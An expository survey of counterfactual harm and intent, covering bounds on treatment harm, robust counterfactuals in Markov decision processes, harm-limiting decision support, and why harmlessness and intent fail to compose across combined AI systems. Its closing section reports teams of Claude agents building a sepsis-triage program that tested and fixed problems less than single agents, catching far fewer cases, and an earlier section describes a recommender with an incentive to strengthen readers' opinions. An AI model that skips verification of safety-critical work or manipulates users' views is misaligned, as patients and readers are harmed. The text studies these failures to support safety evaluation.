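Suppose a perfect trial finds that 50 percent of patients survive without a treatment and 80 percent survive with it. Patients fall into four groups, according to whether they would survive with the treatment and whether they would survive without it. Let h be the share who would die with the treatment but survive without it.

| Kind of patient | Without treatment | With treatment | Share |
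|---|---|---|---|
| Recovers either way | recovers | recovers | 0.5 − h |
| Saved by the treatment | dies | recovers | 0.3 + h |
| Killed by the treatment | recovers | dies | h |
| Dies either way | dies | dies | 0.2 − h |

The shares follow from the trial. The 50 percent who recover without treatment are those who recover either way and those whom the treatment kills, which gives the first row. The 20 percent who die with treatment are those whom it kills and those who die either way, which gives the last row. The treatment saves the remaining patients.

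No share can be negative, so h is at least 0 and at most 0.2. Every value in between fits the trial, including the 0 and 0.1 of the two treatments with equal recovery rates. If p₀ is the recovery rate without treatment and p₁ the rate with it, the general bounds are

max{0, p₀ − p₁} ≤ h ≤ min{p₀, 1 − p₁}.

A larger trial would measure p₀ and p₁ more precisely but would not narrow this range. The range is enough to establish that the treatment kills no more than a quarter of patients, but not whether it kills more than a tenth. If a patient died after treatment, the chance that they would otherwise have lived is h/0.2, which could be anything from 0 to 1 given the trial data.

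A common way to get a single answer is to assume *monotonicity*, which here means that the treatment never kills anyone who would have lived without it. The third row is then empty and h = 0, so the amount of harm is assumed and not measured. The trial could refute monotonicity by showing a lower recovery rate with the treatment, but it cannot confirm it.

Data on what patients choose for themselves can sometimes narrow the range. Suppose half of patients choose the treatment, and 40 percent of them die. The other half refuse it, and all of them die. The trial showed that half of all patients recover without treatment. Since none of the refusers recover, all the choosers would have recovered without it. The treatment therefore killed every chooser who died after taking it, and h is exactly 0.2.

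The choosers' recovery rate without treatment is itself counterfactual, because these patients would in fact take the treatment. Yang and Bareinboim, in *A Hierarchy of Graphical Models for Counterfactual Inferences*, point out that experiments can measure some counterfactual quantities. Researchers could measure this one by recording each patient's choice and then assigning the treatment at random. But no randomized experiment can directly measure the share of patients whom a treatment saves, because that depends on the same person's outcomes both with and without treatment. The invented case gives an exact figure for that share only because the choosers' recovery rate without treatment is 100 percent.

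### Picking an answer in sequential decisions

The same problem arises at every step of a Markov decision process, because its transition probabilities describe only the effects of interventions. Kazemi and Paoletti acknowledge that these probabilities do not determine a unique counterfactual. To get definite answers, their logic PCFTL uses the Gumbel-Max model, which Oberst and Sontag introduced in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models* (2019).

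In this model, the noise at each step consists of one random number G for every possible next state, drawn from a distribution called the Gumbel distribution. The next state is the state s with the highest value of

log P(s | current state, action) + G(s).

This rule reproduces the transition probabilities exactly. To find out what a different action would have led to, the program keeps the same random numbers and changes the probabilities.

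Many other rules reproduce the probabilities. For example, a program could lay the states end to end along a line, give each a length equal to its probability, and pick a random point. The counterfactual answers would then depend heavily on the order of the states.

Oberst and Sontag chose the Gumbel-Max model because it satisfies *counterfactual stability*. This means that if outcome i happened, a different action could have changed it to j only if that action multiplies the probability of j by a larger factor than the probability of i. With only two outcomes, this implies monotonicity. In the trial, treatment multiplies the probability of recovery by 1.6 and the probability of death by 0.4, so a patient who recovered without treatment could not have died with it. The Gumbel-Max model would therefore give a harm of 0 even for the treatment whose actual harm is 0.1.

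Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti (2025), in *Robust Counterfactual Inference in Markov Decision Processes*, calculate bounds instead of picking one model. In their example, an agent in state A can stay there with probability 0.3, move to B with probability 0.4, or move to C with probability 0.3. It moves to B. If it had been in B instead, it could have moved to A or C, which normally have probabilities 0.4 and 0.6.

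| Assumptions | Chance of moving to A | Chance of moving to C |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |
| Gumbel-Max model | 0.35 | 0.65 |
| Stability and counterfactual monotonicity | 0.4 | 0.6 |

Without assumptions, the data do not constrain where the agent would have gone had it been at B. The noise values that move it from A to B have a total probability of 0.4, as do those that move it from B to A. If the two sets of values are identical, the agent would certainly have moved to A, but if they do not overlap, it could not have.

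Lally and colleagues object to the Gumbel-Max answer because it makes C more likely than usual. The agent could have moved to C from its actual state but did not, which seems a poor reason to raise the chance of C. For their own bounds, they therefore also assume *counterfactual monotonicity*, which is different from assuming that a treatment never kills. Under this assumption, seeing an outcome cannot make it less likely in the hypothetical case, and a possible outcome that did not happen cannot become more likely.

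They prove that simple formulas give the exact bounds, so there is no need to solve an optimization problem that grows exponentially with the number of states and actions. They then compute the policy with the best worst-case reward across the remaining models. The table compares this policy with the policy derived from the Gumbel-Max model and gives the average width of the bounds on each transition's probability.

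| Environment | Width, no assumptions | Width, both assumptions | Worst-case reward, robust policy | Worst-case reward, Gumbel-Max policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid world, less random | 0.10 | 0.08 | 346 | 304 |
| Grid world, more random | 0.65 | 0.55 | −81 | −230 |
| Frozen Lake (another grid) | 0.36 | 0.31 | 37 | 3 |
| Sepsis treatment | 0.14 | 0.14 | 1,660 | −85 |
| Aircraft navigation | 0.19 | 0.18 | −99 | −221 |

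The robust policy was bound to win this comparison because it is designed to maximize the worst case, but some of the gaps are large. Lally and colleagues also take the similar widths as evidence that their assumptions exclude few models. But the averages leave out transitions with an upper bound of zero, and stability works by setting upper bounds to zero, so the averages may understate its effect. In the 50 and 80 percent trial, stability alone shrinks the range for h from 0–0.2 to 0. Users can drop either or both assumptions if they have reason to doubt them, and the paper gives formulas for the wider bounds.

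These bounds take the transition probabilities as known. *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties* (Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti, 2026) also allows for error in estimating them from data. One test bounded the reward an optimal policy would have received on runs produced by a worse policy. The true average over all such runs is 333. Bounds based on the true probabilities ran from 249 to 387 on average. Estimating the probabilities from 10,000 simulated runs widened this range to 183–398, and using a million runs narrowed it to 241–389. More data cannot narrow it much further, because nearly all the remaining width comes from not knowing the causal model.

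Lally and colleagues use the bounds to find the smallest set of actions that an agent would have had to change to do better, whichever compatible model is true. They describe this set as a robust relative of an actual cause. In one grid-world run, the agent walked into a fire. Changing one action would have kept it out of the fire in most cases, but the agent needed two changes to have a better than 60 percent chance of reaching the goal. The Gumbel-Max model often underestimated how many changes an agent needed, so an investigator relying on it could blame too few of the agent's decisions.

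### Limiting harm without knowing the model

Bounds can also support a guarantee before deployment. Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez (2024), in *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets*, studied software that helps people classify images by giving them a shortlist of labels they must choose from. The shortlist can improve accuracy, but it does harm when someone who would have been right without it gets the answer wrong.

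The strong assumption is that anyone who would pick the right label from a long list would also pick it from a shorter list that contains it. The shortlist then causes harm exactly when it leaves out the right label and the person would have found that label without the shortlist. Researchers can count such cases from people's unaided answers. But nobody can test the assumption, because that would require observing the same person choose from both lists in the same circumstances.

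A weaker assumption, which an experiment can test, is that people are right at least as often, on average, with the shorter list. This assumption gives only a range for the harm. The lower limit is the count above, and the upper limit adds the cases in which the person was wrong alone and the shortlist contained the right label. The reasoning is similar to that for the 0.2 bound. When the right label is on the list, anyone harmed must get the answer wrong with the list, and the assumption implies that no more people do so than get it wrong alone.

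To keep average harm below a limit α, the software adjusts the length of its shortlists using a sample of n unaided answers. Under the strong assumption, it needs

(harmful cases in the sample + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α.

With 99 answers and a limit of 5 percent, for example, it can allow at most four harmful cases.

Straitouri and colleagues tested the method on noisy photographs, using 32,431 unaided answers from 145 people and 194,407 answers that 2,751 people gave with shortlists. Every system that restricted people's choices did some harm, and the most accurate systems exceeded a harm limit of 1 percent. These results use the strong assumption. Under the weaker one, the range of possible harm was often wide. The guarantee covers only average harm, so one group could suffer much more than another. It also holds only if new cases resemble the sample.

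### What an AI system believes about harm

Similarly, observers cannot infer all of an AI system's beliefs from its behaviour. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* considers a *grounded* system, whose beliefs about the effects of its decisions match the real effects in its training environment. A grounded medical system would know that 50 percent of patients recover without the treatment and 80 percent with it. It might still believe either that the treatment kills nobody or that it kills a fifth of patients. If its only goal is to maximize recoveries, it will recommend the treatment in both cases.

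The range for the system's own estimate of harm is therefore 0 to 0.2, the same as for an outside observer. (The formula printed in the paper's Theorem 6 gives 0.3 to 0.5 for these figures, which is the range for patients who recover either way. Putting the treatment's death rate in place of its recovery rate gives the range that fits the paper's definition of harm.)

Behaviour reveals even less about whether the system considers its decisions fair. The paper's test takes what a person's expected utility would have been in another group and subtracts their actual expected utility. If utility runs from 0 to 1 and the person's expected utility is 0.7, behaviour alone leaves the difference anywhere from −0.7 to 0.3. The range always includes zero, so behaviour can never show that a system believes it is being unfair. It also always has a width of 1, so behaviour cannot show that the system is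 close to fair.

Even a system's future choices can be uncertain. In one example, a medical system has learned the effects of two treatments, and doctors then give patients another drug that holds their blood pressure at a fixed level. Two internal models fit all of the system's earlier behaviour. One predicts a success rate of 80 percent for the first treatment and 20 percent for the second, while the other predicts 40 and 80 percent, so the system might prefer either treatment. This matters for behavioural intent because a policy oracle must specify what an agent would do under interventions that nobody has tried.

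### Whether untestable quantities should guide decisions

Some statisticians think decision makers should ignore quantities like h. Dawid and Senn call Pearl's approach to choosing treatments "dangerously misguided" in *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals* (2023). Standard decision theory compares the results of the available treatments, while Pearl's approach also considers what would have happened to the same patient under the treatment they did not get, which nobody can observe. Dawid calls this use of counterfactuals "utterly meaningless" in *A Conversation with A. Philip Dawid* (2023).

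*Causal Counterfactuals Reconsidered* (2025) traces the dispute to a disagreement about chance. Pearl holds that adding unobserved variables can turn any probabilistic causal model into a meaningful deterministic one, and Dawid denies this. On Pearl's view, every patient in the trial belongs to one of the four rows of the table, even if nobody knows which. But if recovery depends partly on pure chance, there may be no fact about whether a patient who died after treatment would have lived without it. In that case h has no true value for the bounds of 0 and 0.2 to contain.

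Sarvet and Stensrud make a more practical objection in *Perspectives on harm in personalized medicine* (2023). They argue that when the outcome is death, more people will generally die under a counterfactual policy. A policy based only on recovery rates already minimizes expected deaths, so a policy that uses the same information but chooses differently cannot save more people.

Suppose a hospital adds a penalty of λ = 2 for each death that treatment causes, and let h be the proportion of patients who die because of treatment. The hospital will treat patients only if the gain in recoveries, 0.3, exceeds 2h. It therefore treats them if it believes h is 0.1 and refuses if it believes h is 0.2. Refusing means 50 deaths per 100 patients instead of 20. A harm-averse hospital might accept the extra deaths, but it cannot learn from the trial which belief about h is right.

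Mueller and Pearl reply that a counterfactual approach is "vital for effective decision-making policies". They support this with an example in which only a counterfactual analysis appears to detect a harmful treatment. According to *Rejoinder to "Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine"* (2024), the comparison is uneven because only the counterfactual analysis uses data from outside the experiment.

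In the invented case of choosers and refusers, the trial results alone support treating everyone, but the counterfactual analysis shows that this would kill a fifth of patients. A doctor could also consider each patient's choice as an ordinary fact about the patient, like age. The combined data show that choosers recover 60 percent of the time with treatment and always without it, while refusers always recover with treatment and never without it. The doctor would therefore treat only the refusers, and everyone would live. The rejoinder proves that, under Mueller and Pearl's minimal assumptions, the two kinds of analysis always agree about whether a treatment is harmful.

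This result weakens the case for using counterfactuals to choose treatments. It is less relevant to a court deciding whether a treatment killed a particular patient, because choosing better treatments in future would not answer that question. From the trial alone, the probability that the treatment killed the patient could be anywhere between 0 and 1. Evidence about the patient, such as how far the illness had progressed before treatment began, might narrow that range.

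## Whether harmlessness and intent carry over to combined systems

Developers often test AI agents one at a time and then run them together. Testing them separately is enough only if the property being tested *composes*, meaning that a combined system has it whenever each part does. Many ordinary safety requirements compose, but harmlessness and intent generally do not. A stricter test of each agent can still guarantee that a group is harmless.

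### Requirements on traces

*Causality Analysis for Concurrent Reactive Systems*, by Dimitrova, Majumdar and Prabhu, specifies each component by its set of correct traces. Components can be combined if no two set the same output variable and all agree on the possible values of the variables they share. A trace of the combined system meets the combined specification when the part each component can see is correct for that component. So if every component meets its own specification, the combined system meets all of them, along with anything that follows from them.

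In one example, three devices share a solar battery that charges at 31 units per step. One device, the controller, divides at most 30 units per step among all three, and the other two may use no more than the controller allocates to them. If each device follows its own rule, total use stays below 31.

Some hyperproperties do not compose. Generalized noninterference extends noninterference to systems that behave partly at random. Clarkson and Schneider give John McLean's version, which requires that for any two traces, the system has a third with the high inputs of one and the low events of the other. Daryl McCullough showed in the 1980s that two systems can each satisfy generalized noninterference and still leak a secret when someone connects them. A small example shows how this can happen:

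- System A receives a secret bit x, sends a random bit a to system B, and receives a bit b from it. It then publicly displays 1 if x + a + b is odd and 0 if it is even.
- System B sends the random bit b, receives a, and publicly displays 1 if a + b is odd and 0 if it is even.

Each system is secure by itself, because its own random bit could have produced either display for any inputs. But the two displays differ exactly when x = 1, so anyone who sees both learns the secret. This leak requires messages in both directions. If only A sent messages, we could choose a run of A with any secret and any display, and then find a run of B that fits A's message and has any display we like.

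Refinement can also break a hyperproperty, as in the earlier example of a program that may print 0, 1 or a secret bit. Clarkson and Schneider show that refinement always preserves exactly those hyperproperties that are *subset-closed*, meaning that a system that satisfies the hyperproperty still satisfies it after losing some of its traces. Generalized noninterference is not subset-closed, because removing the third trace while keeping the other two can break it.

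Whether harmlessness is subset-closed depends on how we define it. Suppose the action is an input and the traces record all the noise. We could require that the person be at least as well off in each run with the action as in any run with the default and the same noise. This requirement is subset-closed, but a programmer could satisfy it by deleting every run with the default, which leaves nothing to compare. We could prevent this by also requiring a matching default run for each run with the action, but refinement can break that requirement.

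### Joining causal models

Causal models themselves are easy to join. In *Causal models in string diagrams*, Lorenz and Tull (2023) draw each mechanism as a box and each variable as a wire between boxes. They call a model *open* if it has inputs, which are wires that no box in the model supplies. Connecting an output of one model to an input of another means substituting one equation into the other.

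The combined system is an ordinary structural causal model if it has no cycles and we know how the noise in one part relates to the noise in the other. The simplest assumption is that the two noise sources are independent. A cycle can leave the equations without a solution, for example if A copies B while B does the opposite of A.

The two systems that leak the secret bit meet these conditions, and their equations together imply the leak. Similarly, someone with causal models of two agents and their shared environment can calculate what the agents would do together. But separate verdicts on the agents contain much less information than their models.

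### Two agents and one patient

Suppose two AI assistants each prescribe a drug to the same patient. The default is to prescribe nothing, and an injury lowers the patient's utility by 1. In the *interaction* case, the drugs cause an injury only in combination. In the *allergy* case, either drug alone causes the injury, and taking both makes it no worse.

| | Interaction | Allergy |
|---|---|---|
| Harm from one prescription if the other assistant prescribes nothing | 0 | 1 |
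| Harm from one prescription if the other assistant also prescribes | 1 | 0 |
| Harm from both prescriptions, compared with neither | 1 | 1 |

A developer who tests each assistant with the other switched off will miss the interaction. An investigator who asks what difference each assistant made, given what the other did, will clear both in the allergy case. Adding up the individual harms doesn't work either, because the sum is always 0 or 2.

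Using actual causes instead of the but-for test does not solve the problem. *Quantifying Harm* allows several events to form one cause. In the allergy case, if the model doesn't represent which drug acted first, neither prescription is a cause by itself, but the two together are. With the uninjured state as the default utility, each assistant's harm is therefore 0 and the pair's is 1. In the interaction case, each prescription is already a cause by itself, so the pair includes a superfluous event and does not count as a cause. The formula then gives a harm of 1 for each assistant and 0 for the pair. Because it assigns harm only to minimal causes, it does not measure the total harm that a group does.

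*Quantifying Harm* also adjusts expected harm to fit how people judge risk, which creates another problem for combined systems. In one example, a self-driving car travelling at the speed limit has a one-in-a-million chance of a fatal crash on each trip, and driving at 80 percent of the limit would halve that chance. Beckers and colleagues note that people tend to treat such small probabilities as zero, and they allow a weighting that does the same. With that weighting, the extra speed counts as harmless on each trip, even though it adds about a 1 in 2,000 chance of death over 1,000 trips.

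A similar problem affects the proposed penalty for unfairness, which applies when a group's average harm exceeds the whole population's by more than a threshold. Two policies could each cause the same group an excess harm of 60 percent of the threshold and avoid the penalty. If the harms add up, the combined excess would be 120 percent of the threshold, and the penalty would apply.

### A test that composes

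For two agents, there is a simple condition that guarantees harmlessness. Let U(a₁, a₂) be the person's utility when the agents take actions a₁ and a₂, with the noise held fixed, and let 0 stand for each agent's default. Then

U(0, 0) − U(a₁, a₂) = [U(0, 0) − U(a₁, 0)] + [U(a₁, 0) − U(a₁, a₂)].

The left side is the loss the pair causes. The first bracket is the loss from agent 1's action when agent 2 takes its default action. The second is the further loss from agent 2's action, given agent 1's action. If neither bracket is positive, the pair does no harm.

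If at least one bracket is positive, the pair's harm is at most the sum of the positive brackets. This limit also holds on average over the noise. If agent 1's expected harm alone is at most 0.01, and agent 2 adds at most 0.02 when agent 1 is acting, the pair's expected harm is at most 0.03. The pair's harm may be lower than the limit, because one agent can undo the damage another does. If Alice steals $1 from Bob and Eve gives him $1, the brackets are 1 and −1 and the pair does no harm.

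For larger groups, a developer can use the same method by adding the agents one at a time and checking each alongside those already added, with the rest at their defaults. The order affects which agent appears responsible but not the total loss. The method assigns the whole loss to the last assistant added in the interaction case and to the first one added in the allergy case.

These checks depend on what the other agents do, so an update to agent 1 can invalidate the check of agent 2. Developers can avoid this by requiring each agent to be harmless *whatever the others do*. A system of such agents is also harmless, because no bracket can then be positive in any order. However, this requirement is very demanding, and neither prescribing assistant would pass it in either case. Developers also cannot test an agent alongside every system it might meet.

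### Intent in a pair

Suppose two assistants share the commission on a pair of headphones, and both recommend them to a persuadable user who needs only one recommendation to buy them. Neither assistant's recommendation makes a difference given the other's, so neither intends the sale under Ward and colleagues' definition. But a single agent made up of both assistants does intend the sale, because it could have recommended nothing and would then have earned no commission.

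A combined system can also lack an intention that each of its parts has. Suppose two rival assistants promote different brands to a user who is certain to buy one of them. If both or neither make a recommendation, the user picks at random. Each assistant intends the sales that it would lose by staying silent. But a single agent that collected the commissions on both brands would earn the same amount whichever brand the user bought, so it would not intend either sale.

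An auditor who examines each assistant separately can therefore reach a different verdict from one who examines the pair, even if both apply the same definition correctly, so someone has to decide what counts as one agent.

### Effects along a chain

Systems can also act in sequence, with each one's output becoming the next one's input. Suppose a recommendation affects whether a user buys headphones, and buying them affects whether the user subscribes to a music service. For each link, let p be the probability that the effect would happen with the cause but not without it. *Intervention and Conditioning in Causal Bayesian Networks* (2024) calls this the *probability of necessity and sufficiency*. Let q be the probability that the effect would happen without the cause but not with it, as with users who buy the headphones only if nobody recommends them.

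If the recommendation affects subscriptions only through the purchase, and the noise in the two links is independent, then for the whole chain

p = p₁p₂ + q₁q₂ and q = p₁q₂ + q₁p₂.

The term q₁q₂ appears because two reversals cancel out. If a contrary user would subscribe only without the headphones, the recommendation leads to a subscription.

The table uses the two populations from the earlier example, with the same figures for both links.

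| | No contrary users (p = 0.3, q = 0) | Some contrary users (p = 0.4, q = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| Average effect of each link | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Average effect of the chain | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Users who subscribe only if they get the recommendation | 9% | 17% |
| Users who subscribe only if they do not | 0% | 8% |

The average effect of a link is p − q, and these averages multiply along any chain of this kind. The probability of necessity and sufficiency multiplies only if q is zero in at least one link. Experiments on each link can therefore predict the average effect of the chain, but not how many people the chain affects in each direction.

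If q is zero in both links, it is zero for the chain, so a chain of steps that never backfire cannot backfire either. The other figures depend on the noise in the two links being independent. In the population without contrary users, the recommendation brings about a subscription for 9 percent of users if the noise is independent, 30 percent if the same people are persuadable at both links, and none if no one is persuadable at both.

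Reasoning about such combinations has also become a test for AI systems, in *Compositional causal reasoning evaluation in language models* (Maasch and colleagues, 2025).

### New incentives

Joining two causal influence diagrams can create an incentive that neither has alone. Suppose a news recommender's reward is the number of clicks plus a share of advertising revenue. Its designers know that its posts affect readers' opinions, but they treat advertising revenue as an outside input. Their diagram has no path from the recommender's decision through readers' opinions to its utility, so the recommender has no instrumental control incentive over opinions.

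Another company runs a system that buys the advertising. It pays 1 to reach a reader with strong opinions and 0.5 to reach anyone else, but it cannot change what readers think. In the combined diagram, a path runs from the recommender's posts through readers' opinions and advertising revenue to its utility. Making a moderate reader's opinions stronger now raises advertising revenue by 0.5, and the recommender gains a share of that. The recommender therefore has an incentive to strengthen readers' opinions, which neither company could have found in its own diagram.

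Rewarding predicted clicks instead of actual clicks would not remove this incentive, because advertising revenue would still depend on readers' opinions. A path-specific objective could remove it by calculating the revenue as if the recommender had not changed anyone's opinions, but the designers would need to know how the advertising system sets its prices.

The advertising system may also adapt by paying less for strong opinions if it learns that the recommender is manufacturing them. Lewis Hammond and colleagues developed *structural causal games* for such situations, extending causal influence diagrams to several agents, each with its own decisions and utilities. The modeller specifies whether an intervention happens before the agents choose their policies, so they can respond to it, or afterwards.

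When agents can respond, a counterfactual question may have several answers. Suppose two assistants earn a commission only if exactly one of them recommends the headphones. The outcome is stable whichever assistant recommends them, as long as the other stays silent, so the model alone cannot determine which one would recommend them after a change to the environment.

### Finding the faulty component

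When a combined system fails, engineers want to know which component was responsible. Dimitrova and colleagues illustrate the problem with a failure of the shared battery. The controller allocated 12 units per step to device 2, which used more. The controller should then have reduced its own use by the excess, but it did not.

| Units used | Step 2 | Step 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Device 1 (limit 6) | 6 | 6 |
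| Device 2 (limit 12) | 18 | 20 |
| Controller | 7 | 7 |
| Total (limit 31) | 31 | 33 |

*Mitigation* analysis, one of two kinds that Dimitrova and colleagues distinguish, checks whether correcting some components would have prevented the failure even if the others had stayed faulty. Correcting either device 2 or the controller would have been enough. The first correction would have reduced the total at step 3 to 25, and the second would have reduced the controller's use from 7 to 1 and the total to 27.

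*Manifestation* analysis checks whether some components' faults would have caused the failure even if all the other components had behaved correctly. Here, as in the interaction case, the failure needed both faults. In the allergy case, either prescription is enough to cause the injury, so preventing it requires correcting both.

Both kinds of analysis require hypothetical runs, but engineers may have only the specifications and one log. Correcting one component changes the inputs of the others, and the log does not show how a faulty component would have responded to different inputs. Datta and colleagues describe an early method that kept a faulty component's behaviour up to its first error and replaced the rest with correct behaviour. Other researchers found a case where this method missed some causes because it did not fully capture how one component affected another. Later versions also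 replace the parts of the log that the faults might have affected.

Some researchers have responded by first specifying what any such method must achieve. Gössler and Stefani (2016), in *Fault Ascription in Concurrent Systems*, give general constraints on hypothetical runs that are enough to make the analysis correct and complete. *Causality analysis and fault ascription in component-based systems* (2020) presents an analysis that meets a set of such requirements and behaves well under refinement.

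The task is much easier if the components do not interact. *(De-)Composing Causality in Labeled Transition Systems* (Caltais, Leue and Mousavi, 2016) studies two systems that run side by side without communicating and have no actions in common. Suppose action a causes a hazard in one system, and action d followed by e causes a hazard in the other. The causes of "at least one hazard" in the combined system are then either a alone or d followed by e. The causes of "both hazards" are all the interleavings of a with d followed by e, such as d, a, e. Engineers can therefore find the causes in each system separately. This result does not apply to the two prescribing assistants, because their drugs act on the same patient.

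Components that do interact can sometimes be separated at a shared interface. In an example from *Causality and Decision-making* (2025), a database error makes a website's front end fail. The database and front end belong to different subsystems, and a logging component carries every observable event between them. Splitting the system at the logger loses no information, so the analysis still identifies the database error as the cause.

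### Replacing a part with an equivalent one

Engineers often replace a component with another that behaves the same. If the two match only in the runs seen so far, the replacement can change the causal verdict on harm or intent. When every user accepts, the earlier assistant that pesters users who decline produces the same traces as one that lets them leave. Once someone connects the assistants to a user who declines, the pestering one may do harm that the other does not.

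A stronger requirement is that the components behave identically in every environment. Gössler, Sokolsky and Stefani (2017) argue in *Counterfactual Causality from First Principles?* that swapping such components for one another should never change what counts as a cause. They show that Halpern's definition of actual cause, used for harm above, does not meet this standard.

Their example has three variables, A, B and C, each of which can be −1, 0 or 1. Lamp 1 is on if at least two of the variables are equal. Lamp 2 is on if there is at least one value that no variable has. These rules are logically equivalent, because a value is missing exactly when two variables are equal. But lamp 2 has three internal variables, each of which records whether a particular value is missing.

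Suppose A = 1 and B = C = −1, so both lamps are on. Changing either B or C to 0 would turn both lamps off, so B and C are causes of each lamp being on. Changing A to 0 would leave both lamps on, because B and C would still match. But lamp 2 has an internal variable that records that the value 1 is not missing, and a contingency can hold this variable fixed. Changing A to 0 then turns lamp 2 off, so A also counts as a cause of lamp 2 being on, but not of lamp 1 being on.

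The but-for test avoids this problem because it depends only on how the lamps respond to their inputs. Harm formulas based on that test give the same result for any two components that respond identically to every input under every value of the noise, but they don't handle the preemption cases that contingencies do. Halpern and Pearl's earlier definitions also treat the two lamps alike, but only because they count A as a cause in both cases. In 2017, Gössler and colleagues knew of no work on this kind of robustness for structural equations.

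### Teams of AI agents

Recent experiments show that one AI agent's behaviour can be a poor guide to how a team of agents behaves. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams whose agents all ran on the same model, using five of Anthropic's Claude models. In one task, the agents wrote a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. They were told to catch at least 95 percent of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient, but it was impossible to do both. In each team, a project manager divided the work among eight coders.

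| Model | Change in share of sepsis cases caught, team versus single agent |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | −59 percentage points |
| Opus 4.7 | −36 |
| Opus 4.6 | −35 |
| Opus 4.1 | −5 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | −1 |

In a second task, the agents had to build a news recommender that attracted readers without spreading misinformation. Mythos Preview now had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the other models' gaps ranged from 12 to 17 points. A team's result on one task did not predict its result on another.

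Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap in the sepsis task to diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams tested the complete program less often than single agents and were less likely to fix the problems they found. Across the models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams, and the difference fell to 4 points after adjusting for testing, finding and fixing problems. The researchers did not randomly assign these behaviours, so the adjustment does not show how a particular team would have done if it had tested more.

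The experiments varied how the teams worked. Having agents review each other's code did not reliably help. The most reliable remedy was to give one coder authority to fix safety problems anywhere in the program and have the project manager write a shared safety document. In the sepsis task, this brought the teams' results back to the single-agent range.

The experiments measure outcomes and do not apply the causal definitions of harm or intent. Srinivasan and colleagues contrast their behavioural account of diffused responsibility with a formal one by Naumov and Tao, which concerns outcomes that several agents could each have prevented. The injury in the interaction case is such an outcome, since either assistant could have prevented it by prescribing nothing.

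The results do allow a limited conclusion about harm if the default is to use a single agent. By the bounds in the previous section, a fall of 59 points means that for at least 59 percent of sepsis patients, the Mythos Preview team's program would miss sepsis that the single agent's program would catch. This measures the harm from choosing a team. To measure the harm done by one coder, researchers could replace that coder's module with a default version and run the program again on the same patients. They would have to choose the default version and repeat the test with different combinations of the other modules to detect faults that do damage only together.
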